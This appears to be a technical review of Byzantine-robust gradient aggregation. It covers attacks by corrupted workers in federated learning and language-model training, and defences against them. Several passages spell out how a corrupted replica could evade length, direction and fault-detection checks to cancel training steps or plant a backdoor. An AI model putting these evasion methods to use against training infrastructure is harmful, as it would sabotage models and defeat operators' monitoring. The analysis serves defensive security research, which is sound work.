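With L₁ = 0, this is the usual assumption. The loss x⁴ satisfies the weaker condition but not the usual one.

Their method combines worker momentum with a robust rule and then rescales the aggregate to a fixed length, so that neither an attacker nor a very steep region can cause an oversized step. After K steps, the smallest expected gradient length so far is at most a term of order 1/K^(1/4) plus

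4κζ

where κ is a version of the robustness coefficient based on distances instead of squared distances, and ζ measures how much the honest workers' data differ. When the workers share the same data, ζ is zero and the gradient can become as small as the operator likes.

The part of the bound that depends on K shrinks slowly, taking 16 times as many steps to halve. The share from an attacker exploiting honest noise is 4κσ/K^(1/4), where σ is again one worker's total noise. That is 0.4κσ after 10,000 steps and still 0.13κσ after a million. The theory also sets the momentum according to the length of the run, averaging over roughly 1,000 gradients in a million-step run, while the experiments used β = 0.9.

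Bolatov and colleagues say the proof can be extended to noise so prone to extreme values that its variance is infinite, which would remove another assumption. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* extends the worker-momentum analysis to optimisers that measure the size of an update differently. It first bounds the noise in Euclidean distance, then converts the bound to the optimiser's measure. For Muon, this conversion can multiply the bound by the square root of the weight matrix's rank, or 64 for a matrix of rank 4,096.

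### When tracking fails

Tracking fails when workers' data differ, because an honest worker with unusual data is also biased in the same direction at every step. Its total drifts away from the others' in proportion to T, just as an attacker's does. More steps don't help the server tell the two apart, so the term 4κζ remains however long training continues.

A short attack can also end before the attackers' totals stand out. With a shift of 0.1σ per step, a 100-step attack moves an attacker's total by only one standard deviation, and deviations of that size are common among 25 workers.

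Tracking also depends on the same workers staying corrupted. If a different fifth of the workers adds the same shift at each step, every worker's total drifts by about the same amount and none stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that convergence is then impossible for any algorithm. An operator can stop attackers from returning under new names by registering all workers in advance, but registration doesn't help if the corruption moves between machines. SafeguardSGD tolerates slow changes in which workers are corrupted by readmitting every worker at the start of each long window. It kept good accuracy under the small-shift attack with a reset every six passes through the data, but it can't handle a corrupted group that changes at every step.

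How much momentum helps in that situation depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker corrupts the gradients that workers compute, the bias enters every worker's running average. If the attacker only replaces messages on their way to the server, each worker's own average stays clean, and its next genuine message still has little noise. Worker momentum should then keep working, even though a filter that adds up the received messages would not flag any worker.

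## Do the attacks work outside small image classifiers?

Attacks that evade robust aggregation also work on image models with millions of parameters and on language models during fine-tuning. But models trained with robust rules lose almost no accuracy when only a very small share of devices is corrupted, which is the realistic case for federated learning on phones. As of December 2026, no published test appears to cover a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch.

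### The early experiments

Baruch et al., Xie et al. and Fang et al. tested their attacks mainly on small image classifiers. Those in *A Little Is Enough* had up to about a million parameters. The three groups used 25 to 100 workers and corrupted 20% to 48% of them in most tests. Batches were small, often under 100 images per worker. The server used ordinary gradient descent, whereas people usually train language models with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter.

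A larger share of corrupted workers directly helps the attacker, as does the extra noise from smaller batches. The effects of model size and optimiser are harder to predict, and researchers have tested them much less.

### What happens when few participants are corrupted?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that earlier papers assumed far too many corrupted participants for federated learning on phones. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control 250 million devices to corrupt 25% of them. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of about $25 per device.

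They put the practical limit at 0.01% of participants for an attacker who breaks into devices and rewrites their updates, and at 0.1% for one who only alters the data on them. These limits are judgements based on surveys and discussions among experts. Buying 0.01% of Gboard's devices would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep up with changes to the app, and might find fraud or ransomware a better use of the devices.

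The table shows accuracy with plain averaging at these limits.

| Dataset | Participants | Selected per round | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% | Rewritten updates, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives losses of about 5 points instead of 2 for altered data, and about 2 points instead of 10 for rewritten updates. The last CIFAR-10 figure can't describe a fixed group of corrupted participants, because 0.01% of 1,000 participants is a tenth of a participant.

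The results of Shejwalkar and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. An attacker who rewrites an update can multiply it by a number like 10²⁰, and the model then stops learning as soon as the server selects one corrupted participant. With 50 participants selected per round and 0.01% corrupted, the server selects a corrupted participant in about 0.5% of rounds, so about 92% of 500-round runs would include at least one such round. The first would come after about 200 rounds on average.

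The reported accuracy is the highest reached in any round, so it mostly reflects training before that point. To get that accuracy, an operator would have to notice the collapse and go back to an earlier version of the model. Production systems can also select up to 5,000 participants per round, according to the same paper. At that size, 39% of rounds would include a corrupted participant.

The evidence for robust rules is stronger. The tests covered MultiKrum, the trimmed mean and norm-bounding, which shortens any update above a fixed length and then averages. They used existing attacks and a new one, in which the attacker trains the model to do badly on ordinary data and scales the resulting update to do the most damage after aggregation. With all three rules, accuracy fell by at most 1 percentage point at the practical limits, and by less than 1 point in most settings even with 1% of participants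 corrupted.

They also ran a 5,000-round test with 0.1% of participants corrupted, to see whether slow poisoning would add up. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm-bounding lost less than 5%. Even a steady push is very weak at that share, because a shift of 1σ by the corrupted participants moves the plain mean by an average of only 0.001σ per round.

Later attacks address the criticism in different ways. *BadSampler* (2024) keeps its experiments within the paper's practical ranges. Its attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose what it has learned while learning something else. PoisonedFL adds fake participants, so the attacker doesn't need to break into devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that production systems block fake accounts, so the threat from PoisonedFL depends on how well an operator checks who joins.

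The low share of corrupted participants matters more than the selection of a few participants per round, because min-max still did heavy damage under plain averaging when Mouri and colleagues kept 20% of participants corrupted. Such low shares require a huge number of participants. In a run with 25 workers, a single corrupted worker is 4% of the total and takes part in every step. The closest case in Shejwalkar and colleagues' paper is training between organisations such as banks, where up to 100 participants all take part in every round. They tested only altered data there, and it had no effect even with plain averaging. They dismissed rewritten updates because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally maintained system for a long time. That is a reason to expect few such attacks, but it doesn't show that robust rules would limit the damage from one.

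### Language models

In Lee and colleagues' tests on BERT, HIDRA cut accuracy by about half unless the server used RandEigen. This is the clearest evidence of damage to a language model. Lee and colleagues had excluded attacks that barely bias each step from RandEigen's scope, and a later attack of this kind evades it.

Huang, Shao and Baluta (*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, 2026) designed the method, CamoMark, for participants who want to prove later that a model was trained on their data. The participants train on text with a watermark, a statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect, and the finished model retains a trace of it. The server is the adversary here because it uses robust aggregation to remove the watermark. For the filter, however, these participants are no different from corrupted workers trying to plant something in the model.

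CamoMark disguises each update in three steps:

1. The participant trains a private copy of the model on its own ordinary text, to estimate what an honest gradient looks like.
2. It adjusts the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model) of the watermarked text until their gradient is close to the honest one, while keeping them close to their original values.
3. It computes its update from the adjusted embeddings and sends it.

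The tests used 30 participants, two of them with watermarks, and models of 410 million to a billion parameters. The server applied the aggregated updates with Adam. The tests measured detection with a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong signal if the model had never trained on the watermarked text. With a standard watermark and plain averaging, the p-values were below 0.00001. RandEigen removed that watermark, raising the p-values to 0.39 or higher. When CamoMark was used against RandEigen, the p-values were between 0.004 and 0.046 in all six combinations of model and dataset.

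Simply mixing a watermarked update with an honest one worked in only one of the six combinations. Huang and colleagues explain that a smaller deviation can still have an unusual direction, which RandEigen can detect. Their method keeps the deviation small and consistent, so it accumulates over 150 to 300 rounds.

The method also worked when participants had different kinds of text and the server used nearest-neighbour mixing with MultiKrum. The watermark was easier to hide when the participants' data differed more. With such data, RandEigen removed every participant's update in some rounds.

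These results show that a small group can evade a strong filter, but the group wasn't trying to damage the model. Huang and colleagues report no meaningful loss of quality, and perplexity on general web text rose by at most 1.6%. One of Qwen's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, doesn't fit this well. After fine-tuning on one dataset, Qwen scored 34.9% with ordinary data and plain averaging but 27.9% with CamoMark and RandEigen.

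They attribute the losses to RandEigen removing too many honest updates. But the score was 33.2% with RandEigen and the standard watermark, so filtering may not explain the whole drop. The other models' scores changed by at most 1.5 points.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested attackers who did want to do damage. Seven participants, two of them malicious, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 to sort news articles and questions by topic. The malicious participants limited how far their updates moved the model, to avoid detection. MultiKrum selected them in some rounds and gave them the same weight as the honest participants it selected. FLTrust also failed to separate the two groups. Another defence, FoolsGold, suppressed both attackers but excluded one honest participant for most of the training.

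The researchers' own defence trains a small neural network to recognise which updates fit the group's pattern, and it gave the attackers' updates almost no weight. Its accuracy was 2.3 to 7 percentage points higher than MultiKrum's, depending on the model and task. The paper has no run without attackers, so we can't tell how much the attack lowered accuracy. MultiKrum also averages only five of the seven updates, so part of the gap could come from discarding honest ones.

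Researchers have trained only much smaller language models from scratch under attack. Bolatov and colleagues trained a 400,000-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the median or the geometric median, and tested reversed gradients, a shift of 1σ, and an attack in which malicious workers send honest gradients for 50 steps before reversing them. Training still worked, with perplexity falling from over 60 to between 10 and 13. Their normalised momentum method ended between 10.1 and 10.7. The comparison includes only runs under attack, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much damage the attacks did.

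*Byzantine-Robust Muon* tests a larger model, a byte-level language model with 38 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Under four attacks, Muon gave lower perplexity than ordinary or normalised gradient descent.

| Test | Model | Workers (corrupted) | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | BERT, 134M, fine-tuned | 20 (4) | HIDRA | filter in blocks | accuracy 43.7%, from 94.5% |
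| Lee and colleagues | BERT, 134M, fine-tuned | 20 (4) | HIDRA | RandEigen | accuracy 92.7%, from 94.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | three models, 410M to 1B, fine-tuned | 30 (2) | CamoMark | RandEigen | watermark detected, little loss in most tests |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 0.5B, fine-tuned | 7 (2) | updates of limited size | MultiKrum | accuracy 85.7% on news, loss unknown |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1.2B, fine-tuned | 7 (2) | updates of limited size | MultiKrum | accuracy 89.2% on news, loss unknown |
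| Bolatov and colleagues | GPT, 0.4M, from scratch | 20 (3) | three attacks | mixing, then three rules | perplexity 10.1 to 10.7, loss unknown |

Published tests have therefore covered the behaviour of billion-parameter models, but not the aggregation of billion-parameter gradients. Both Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. On the 1.2-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, adapters like those of Huang and colleagues would contain about 2.4 million numbers, so the server would combine shorter vectors than it would for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters.

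### Does the optimiser matter?

With gradient descent, halving the noise halves the attacker's push, because each step is proportional to the aggregated gradient. Adam instead divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is close to zero, and 5 of 25 workers shift their values by 1σ. Under plain averaging, the attack shifts the average by 0.2σ, and the honest workers leave noise of about 0.18σ. As a fraction of its full step size, Adam's average step in the attacker's direction is about

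0.2σ / √((0.2σ)² + (0.18σ)²) = 0.74

The σ cancels out, so larger batches don't slow this drift as long as the true gradient stays small compared with the noise. An optimiser that uses only the sign of each entry gives almost the same result. The parameter still stops where the true gradient balances the shift, and larger batches bring that point closer to the best value. Adam therefore mainly changes how quickly the attack takes effect, which matters most where the loss is nearly flat and gradient descent would drift slowly. The available comparisons of optimisers don't test this prediction directly.

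*Byzantine-Robust Muon* compares several optimisers on CIFAR-10 with 5 of 25 workers corrupted, using the geometric median and worker momentum throughout. Under an attack that adapts to the defence, ResNet-18 reached 74.0% accuracy with Muon and 41.3% with sign updates. The gap was about as large without an attack, when the accuracies were 88.0% and 54.3%. The attack lowered accuracy by 14 points with Muon and 13 with sign updates.

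The next table shows accuracy with and without stronger attacks. AdamW is a common version of Adam, and ViT-Tiny is a small image model with the same basic design as a language model.

| Model and starting point | Attack | Muon | Other optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, untrained | directional | 88.1% to 30.4% | AdamW, 66.7% to 17.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, untrained | directional | 66.5% to 25.3% | AdamW, 64.7% to 18.0% |
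| ViT-Tiny, untrained | reversed gradient | 66.5% to 31.7% | AdamW, 64.7% to 21.5% |
| ResNet-18, already trained | directional | 91.4% to 83.7% | normalised descent, 90.8% to 82.3% |
| ResNet-18, already trained | reversed gradient | 91.4% to 85.0% | normalised descent, 90.8% to 82.4% |

Muon lost fewer points than AdamW on ViT-Tiny but more on ResNet-18. The fairest comparison is in the last two rows, where both optimisers continued from the same trained model. There, Muon lost 0.8 points less than AdamW under the directional attack, a difference that could be chance, and 1.9 points less under the reversed gradient. The choice of optimiser had little effect on robustness in that test.

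Whether the model is already trained when the attack begins seems to matter more. The directional attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 58 points when the model started untrained, but by only 8 when it started trained. Part of the difference may come from the length of the attack, which lasted 500 rounds on the untrained model and 200 on the trained one. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning tests could understate the damage to a model trained from scratch.

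Robust aggregation helped only against strong attacks. Under mild attacks, averaging did as well as the geometric median or better. In another test, the attacker tried four candidate messages against the geometric median before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median.

### What changes in a larger run?

Operators of large runs can usually give each worker much more data than these experiments did. With 100,000 independent examples per worker, instead of the 83 that Baruch and colleagues used on MNIST, a shift of 1σ would be about 35 times smaller if the noise from a single example stayed the same. This is an extrapolation, because the language-model results above (accuracies, perplexities and detection rates) don't show how noisy the workers' gradients were.

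Shuffling the data across workers also helps. With 8 of 25 workers corrupted and sending small reversed gradients, Muon reached 69.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each worker's data came mostly from a few classes, but 90.1% when the classes were spread almost evenly. A data-parallel run normally resembles the second case. But when the data are uneven, average accuracy can hide damage. The adaptive attack that reduced Muon's average accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0% reduced its accuracy on the worst class from 72.4% to 25.1%.

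HIDRA should be more effective against larger models, because its error grows with the square root of the number of blocks. BERT's 134 million parameters would form about 134,000 blocks of 1,000, making the total error about 370 times the error in one block. The BERT result doesn't confirm this, though, because accuracy was almost as low with plain averaging, which doesn't use blocks.

Large training runs usually also clip the aggregated gradient, shortening it whenever it exceeds a set length. Clipping limits the damage from one huge update, but it doesn't reduce an attacker's small shift relative to the honest gradient, because it shrinks both by the same factor.

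Norm-bounding limits the size of each worker's update before averaging, which also limits how much any one worker can contribute. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm-bounding lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 10% of participants corrupted. Bolatov and colleagues use fixed-length steps, which reached 86% accuracy on MNIST when corrupted workers reversed their gradients, compared with about 82% for ordinary momentum with the same kind of learning-rate schedule. The fixed-length steps made little difference when the corrupted workers used false labels or behaved honestly at first.

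## What do the attacks imply for corrupted machines in a datacenter run?

In a run that averages 128 replicas, one corrupted replica can reverse every update if nobody checks the length of its gradient. With a length check, it can still cancel about a tenth of each update if the replicas' gradients are very noisy, and less if they aren't. These figures are calculations, because no published experiment appears to have attacked gradient averaging in a large datacenter run.

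### How does a datacenter run differ from the papers' model?

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta divided the work. The eight GPUs in a server shared the calculations within each layer (tensor parallelism), and 16 servers each held a different group of layers (pipeline parallelism). One replica therefore spanned 128 GPUs, and the main stage of the run had 128 replicas. At each step, a replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, so the total batch was about 16.8 million tokens.

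The basic arrangement has changed little since. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) still describes the prevailing approach as a fixed pool of identical accelerators that have one owner and exchange gradients at every step. The table compares this with the setting that most research on corrupted workers assumes.

| | Research papers | Datacenter run |
|---|---|---|
| Who combines the gradients | a reliable central server | the replicas' own GPUs |
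| What a worker is | usually one machine | many machines, 16 servers in Llama 3 |
| Data | from one source, or different for each worker | shuffled by the operator |
| If a worker sends nothing | the server records zeros | the whole run stalls |
| One corrupted worker's share | 4% of 25 workers | 0.8% of 128 replicas |
| Who owns the machines | possibly strangers | the operator |

Several of these differences help the operator. Because the data is shuffled, honest replicas' gradients differ only through noise, as the guarantees for Krum and the median assume. The operator can also log what each machine does for weeks, which makes tracking replicas over many steps much easier than in federated learning. An attacker has to get into machines that professionals maintain, instead of simply signing up.

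The lack of a reliable server is a disadvantage. In Llama 3's run, each GPU received the summed gradient for only a small share of the parameters, about 25 million, then updated that share and sent the result to the other replicas. The work that the research papers assign to a reliable server is therefore spread over the same machines that might be corrupted. A corrupted GPU could alter its share of the parameters after the averaging, and no aggregation rule would correct the change.

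A robust rule also needs each replica's separate gradient, which can't be recovered from the sum. The replicas could exchange their separate gradients without sending more data in total. Instead of passing partial sums around a ring, each GPU would receive 128 versions of its own share of the gradient and could then take their median. To filter whole gradients, each GPU would have to compute the inner products between replicas for its own share, and the GPUs would then add up their 128 × 128 tables of inner products. Filtering each share separately would recreate the weakness that HIDRA exploits. With 16,384 separate blocks, the total error would be 128 times the error in one block.

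The number of replicas can also change during a run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on texts of 131,072 tokens, it spread each replica over 2,048 GPUs, which left eight replicas. Corrupting one of the run's 2,048 servers could then affect an eighth of the gradient.

### Does any large run use robust aggregation?

No large datacenter run is publicly known to use robust aggregation. Meta describes an ordinary sum of the replicas' gradients in 32-bit precision. The leading labs publish few details of their current systems, so one of them could be using a robust rule privately.

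The closest published case is a run over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens with participants whom nobody had vetted. Each participant trained for 30 local steps and then sent a compressed version of the total change. A validator decided whose changes to use:

1. It applied the changes from a sample of participants one at a time and measured whether each lowered the loss on small batches of data.
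2. It kept a running ranking of participants, and checked all of them for simpler problems such as being out of step with the shared model.
3. It selected the best-scoring participants for the round.

The participants then scaled the selected changes relative to their median length and averaged them. The scaling prevented anyone from dominating the average by sending a huge change.

The loss test should expose a reversed gradient, but a small steady bias may change the loss too little in one round to be detected. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a datacenter on nearly twice as much text. Such checks are therefore compatible with large-scale training. But unless somebody deliberately attacked the run, its success is only weak evidence that the checks stop attackers.

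Avraham and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model with 330 contributed machines, most of them consumer GPUs. Their system relies partly on a gatekeeper that verifies each participant's software before admitting the participant.

For a datacenter run, the realistic baseline is therefore plain averaging, usually followed by clipping of the averaged gradient.

### How noisy is one replica's gradient?

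McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale, which measures noise relative to the gradient. In its simple form it is

noise scale = tr(Σ) / ‖g‖²

where g is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over all parameters. For a batch of B independent examples,

squared noise / squared gradient = noise scale / B

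so the noise scale is the batch size at which the noise is as long as the gradient itself. In the one-parameter model, a single example has a standard deviation of 4. At w = 5 the gradient is 2, and the noise scale is 16/4 = 4 examples. At w = 3.2 the gradient is only 0.2, and the noise scale is 400. McCandlish and colleagues found a similar rise during real training runs.

The noise scale is a proposed guide to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. According to the underlying theory, a run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and uses twice the minimum amount of data.

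A data-parallel run already produces the measurements needed to estimate the noise scale. Suppose there are 128 replicas, the squared length of one replica's gradient averages 129, and the squared length of the overall average is 2. Averaging across replicas divides the squared length of the noise by 128 and leaves the true gradient unchanged. The true gradient must therefore have a squared length of 1, and the noise in each replica's gradient must have an average squared length of 128. The noise scale is then 128 times one replica's batch, which is the whole batch.

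Measurements for language models conflict. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) directly measured the critical batch size of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, by restarting training from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes. The critical batch size began near zero, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

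*OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) published the noise scale throughout more than 400 training runs. For language models of up to a billion parameters, it ended between 0.5 million and 1 million tokens in well-tuned runs. Models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale at the same loss, so larger models reach higher values mainly because they reach a lower loss. However, raising the learning rate 8- or 16-fold changed the measured noise scale by nearly a factor of ten.

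Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale underestimates the critical batch size for language models, but by much less than Merrill and colleagues reported. They point out that the earlier work used a looser definition, closer to the largest batch that doesn't break training. That could explain part of the gap. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate of the critical batch size.

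The ratio of noise to gradient follows from the definition, so it holds whichever side of the dispute is right about how to choose a batch size. But if useful batches are much larger than the noise scale, operators will use them, and each replica's gradient will be less noisy than in the example below.

### One corrupted replica out of 128

Suppose 128 replicas share a batch equal to the noise scale. The noise in the average of 128 honest gradients then has the same length as the true gradient. Each replica sees 1/128 of the batch, so its noise is √128, or about 11.3, times as long as the true gradient. In a model with many parameters, this noise is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, so an honest replica's gradient is √(1 + 128), or about 11.4, times as long as the true one.

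A corrupted replica can send a vector of this ordinary length that points exactly against the true gradient. The component of the average along the true gradient is then

(127 − 11.4) / 128 = 0.90

so one replica cancels about a tenth of the step. Ten such replicas leave 3% of it, and eleven reverse it slightly.

This assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient. A replica that only reverses its own gradient cancels 2/128 of the step, or 1.6%, because its gradient is almost all noise. The last averaged gradient would be a much better estimate of the true gradient. In this example, the noise in that average is as long as the true gradient. If the true gradient had hardly changed since, a replica that sent the reversed average, scaled to the usual length of a replica's gradient, would cancel about 7% of the step.

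If nobody limits the length of each replica's gradient, the attacker can do far more. A vector 255 times as long as the true gradient, or 22 times as long as an ordinary replica's gradient, makes the average an exact reversal of the true gradient plus the usual amount of noise. The average has the same length as before, so clipping has no effect and a chart of the overall gradient norm would look normal, although the loss would soon rise. The operator would see the problem at once in the lengths of the separate gradients, which it already needs to measure the noise scale.

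The next table compares three ways of combining the gradients. The comparison assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that both the noise and the gradient are spread evenly over all parameters.

| Method | Most that one replica can cancel | Replicas needed to reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | all of it, and reverse it | 1 |
| Average, with each replica held to the ordinary length | 10% | 11 |
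| Median | 11% | 9 |

In this example, simply capping the length of each replica's gradient protects about as well as the median. It also allows smaller batches, because without an attack the median of normally distributed values is about 25% noisier than their average, and an operator would need batches about 57% larger to compensate. Krum would be a poor choice because it uses a single replica's gradient, in which the noise is 11 times as large as the signal.

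#### What the lower bound permits

For rules that use only one step's gradients, the worst-case limit on squared error is f/(n − 2f) times the squared honest noise, where f of the n replicas are corrupted. With one corrupted replica out of 128, that factor is 1/126. The squared noise is about 127 times the squared length of the true gradient, so the permitted error is about as long as the true gradient and could cancel the whole step.

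This worst case needs very unusual honest gradients. In the two clusters that prove the limit, 126 honest replicas send the same vector, and all the honest noise comes from one other honest replica. To produce as much noise as in this example, that replica's gradient would have to be 128 times the true gradient's length away from the rest. When the operator shuffles the data, every replica's gradient is about 11 times that length from the true gradient. The 11% for the median is a more realistic guide to what one replica could do.

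#### Length and direction

A directional test can detect the reversed vector of ordinary length, which a length test would miss. The operator could measure the cosine similarity between each replica's gradient and the average of the other 127. An honest replica would score about 0.06, because its gradient is mostly noise, while the reversed vector would score about −0.71.

Such a score is very unlikely to arise by chance. Real noise is probably larger in some directions than in others, which makes honest machines' scores vary more. But even if all the noise were spread evenly across just 1,000 directions, those scores would typically vary by only about 0.03.

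The directional test doesn't stop every attack. A corrupted replica could send the true gradient plus a vector as long as ordinary noise, in a direction the attacker chooses. The resulting gradient's length, its similarity to the average and its distance from the other replicas' gradients would all be ordinary. The average would move by 9% of the gradient's length in the chosen direction at every step, which might suit an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor. A running total for each replica would reveal the attack after about 25 steps.

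#### How much depends on the noise scale?

The table repeats the calculation for the way Llama 3 split its batch, with 131,072 tokens per replica and three possible noise scales. Nobody has published the run's actual noise scale.

| Noise scale, tokens | One replica's noise, in gradient lengths | Step cancelled by one reversed vector | Such replicas needed to reverse the step | Corrupted replicas at which the lower bound permits an error as long as the gradient |
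|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 11.3 | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 1 million | 2.8 | 3% | 33 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2% | 55 | 47 |

The measurements by Aach and colleagues are closest to the middle row, but their largest model had a billion parameters. A model as large as Llama 3 reaches a lower loss, which should raise the noise scale. The results of Merrill and colleagues point towards the bottom row or below. The example at the top therefore relies on an assumption that favours the attacker.

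The attack is easier with fewer replicas. With eight replicas and a batch equal to the noise scale, each replica's gradient is three times as long as the true one. One corrupted replica can halve the step by sending a vector of that length pointing opposite to the true gradient, and two can cancel it.

These losses don't carry over exactly to Adam. Adam rescales each parameter's update, so cancelling a tenth of the gradient doesn't necessarily shorten the step by a tenth.

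### What can accidental faults tell us?

Datacenter machines already send wrong gradients by accident. One cause is silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces wrong results without an error message. Meta attributed to it six of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that Google and Alibaba have also seen it at scale, and that it appeared every week or two while Google trained Gemini. These figures include only detected cases.

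The clearest evidence about the size of such errors comes from Ma and colleagues, who studied 15 faulty Amazon machines. They trained the same model on each faulty machine and a healthy one, and copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step so that errors couldn't build up. The largest gradient error on any machine was 5.1% of the gradient's length, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error never exceeded 2%.

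When the researchers stopped correcting the parameters, the models on most machines drifted away from the healthy machine's model at similar rates, even though some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the shape of the loss drives the drift once an error has started it. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its model began to drift quickly. The training loss matched the healthy machine's throughout.

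Models fine-tuned on faulty machines usually answered test questions about as well as the model fine-tuned on a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the data had been shuffled differently. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model's accuracy on a reading-comprehension test was 0%, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model. Similar jumps earlier in training had done no lasting harm on other machines.

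Each of these models ran entirely on one machine. In the example with 128 replicas, an error of 5.1% in one replica's gradient would change the average by less than 0.5% of the true gradient's length. The reversed vector does about 21 times as much damage in a single step, in the worst possible direction. So the Amazon results show that small errors can go unnoticed, but not how much harm a deliberate error would do.

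*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a similar range of outcomes in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults resembled harmless numerical noise, while others caused brief jumps in the loss and the gradient norm, or a lasting drift in the parameters. The paper's detector looks for the patterns that harmful faults produce.

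Such detectors work less well on small errors. *TrainSDC* tests one on injected faults in two models of roughly a billion parameters or less. The detector caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught 86% and 78% of the faults that changed 100,000 values, but only 43% and 41% of those that changed ten. An accidental fault that affects few values may well do no harm, but an attacker could choose the few values that matter.

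#### How does ByteDance find a faulty machine?

In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ByteRobust, a system that manages failures in the company's training clusters. They warn that one machine's corrupted gradient can contaminate the update that all the others receive, and that averaging hides where the error came from. In one case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines.

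ByteRobust watches for invalid values and for sudden changes such as a fivefold jump in the loss or the gradient norm. When the loss becomes invalid, it stops the run and works through a series of checks:

1. It runs standard tests of the GPUs and the network.
2. Every machine runs one training step of a small reference model on the same input, and the system removes any machine whose output isn't identical to the others'.
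3. It restarts the run in case the fault was temporary, and then tries again without recent changes to the code.
4. If the run still fails, it replays a smaller version of the job on groups of machines.

The last check finds the faulty machine by grouping the machines in two ways. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. The system first makes six groups of four neighbours, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the machines by taking every sixth one, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failed groups.

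This works well for accidental corruption. Wan and colleagues report that a silent corruption incident typically involves only one machine. In 19 large jobs, just 1.23% of failures required the group replay.

An attacker could avoid most of these checks. The alarms respond to large, sudden changes, but the reversed average in the example leaves the gradient norm unchanged, and a smaller bias might also barely affect the loss. ByteRobust starts the tests only after an alarm, and even during those tests a machine under an attacker's control could compute correctly, then resume sending wrong values. Some faulty hardware already behaves a little like this. ByteDance's engineers struggled to reproduce an intermittent fault, and one of Amazon's machines made far fewer errors when the researchers monitored it more closely, probably because the monitoring slowed the chips down.

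Accidental errors also aren't directed at a goal, whereas an attacker could repeat a small error in the same direction for weeks. In the 128-replica example, an error equal in length to Amazon's worst would add up to 4.5 gradient lengths over 1,000 steps if it always pointed the same way and the honest gradients didn't counteract it.

### Why doesn't robust aggregation protect pipeline stages?

Robust aggregation compares the replicas' finished gradients, but a large replica is itself a chain of machines. In a pipeline, each stage holds some of the layers and sends its results, called activations, to the next stage, which sends back the gradients with respect to those activations. No aggregation rule checks this traffic. A corrupted stage can therefore cause honest stages before and after it to compute wrong gradients, even though their own machines are working correctly.

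If the pipelines are separate, as in a fixed grid of replicas, a corrupted machine can affect other replicas only through the combined gradient. A robust rule can then treat the whole replica as one corrupted worker. But a single corrupted machine is enough to corrupt its replica. In Llama 3's layout, with 16 servers per replica, corrupting a random 1% of the servers would affect about 15% of the replicas. An attacker who could choose the servers would need only 64 out of 2,048, or about 3%, to affect half the replicas, and no aggregation rule can be robust when half the replicas are corrupted.

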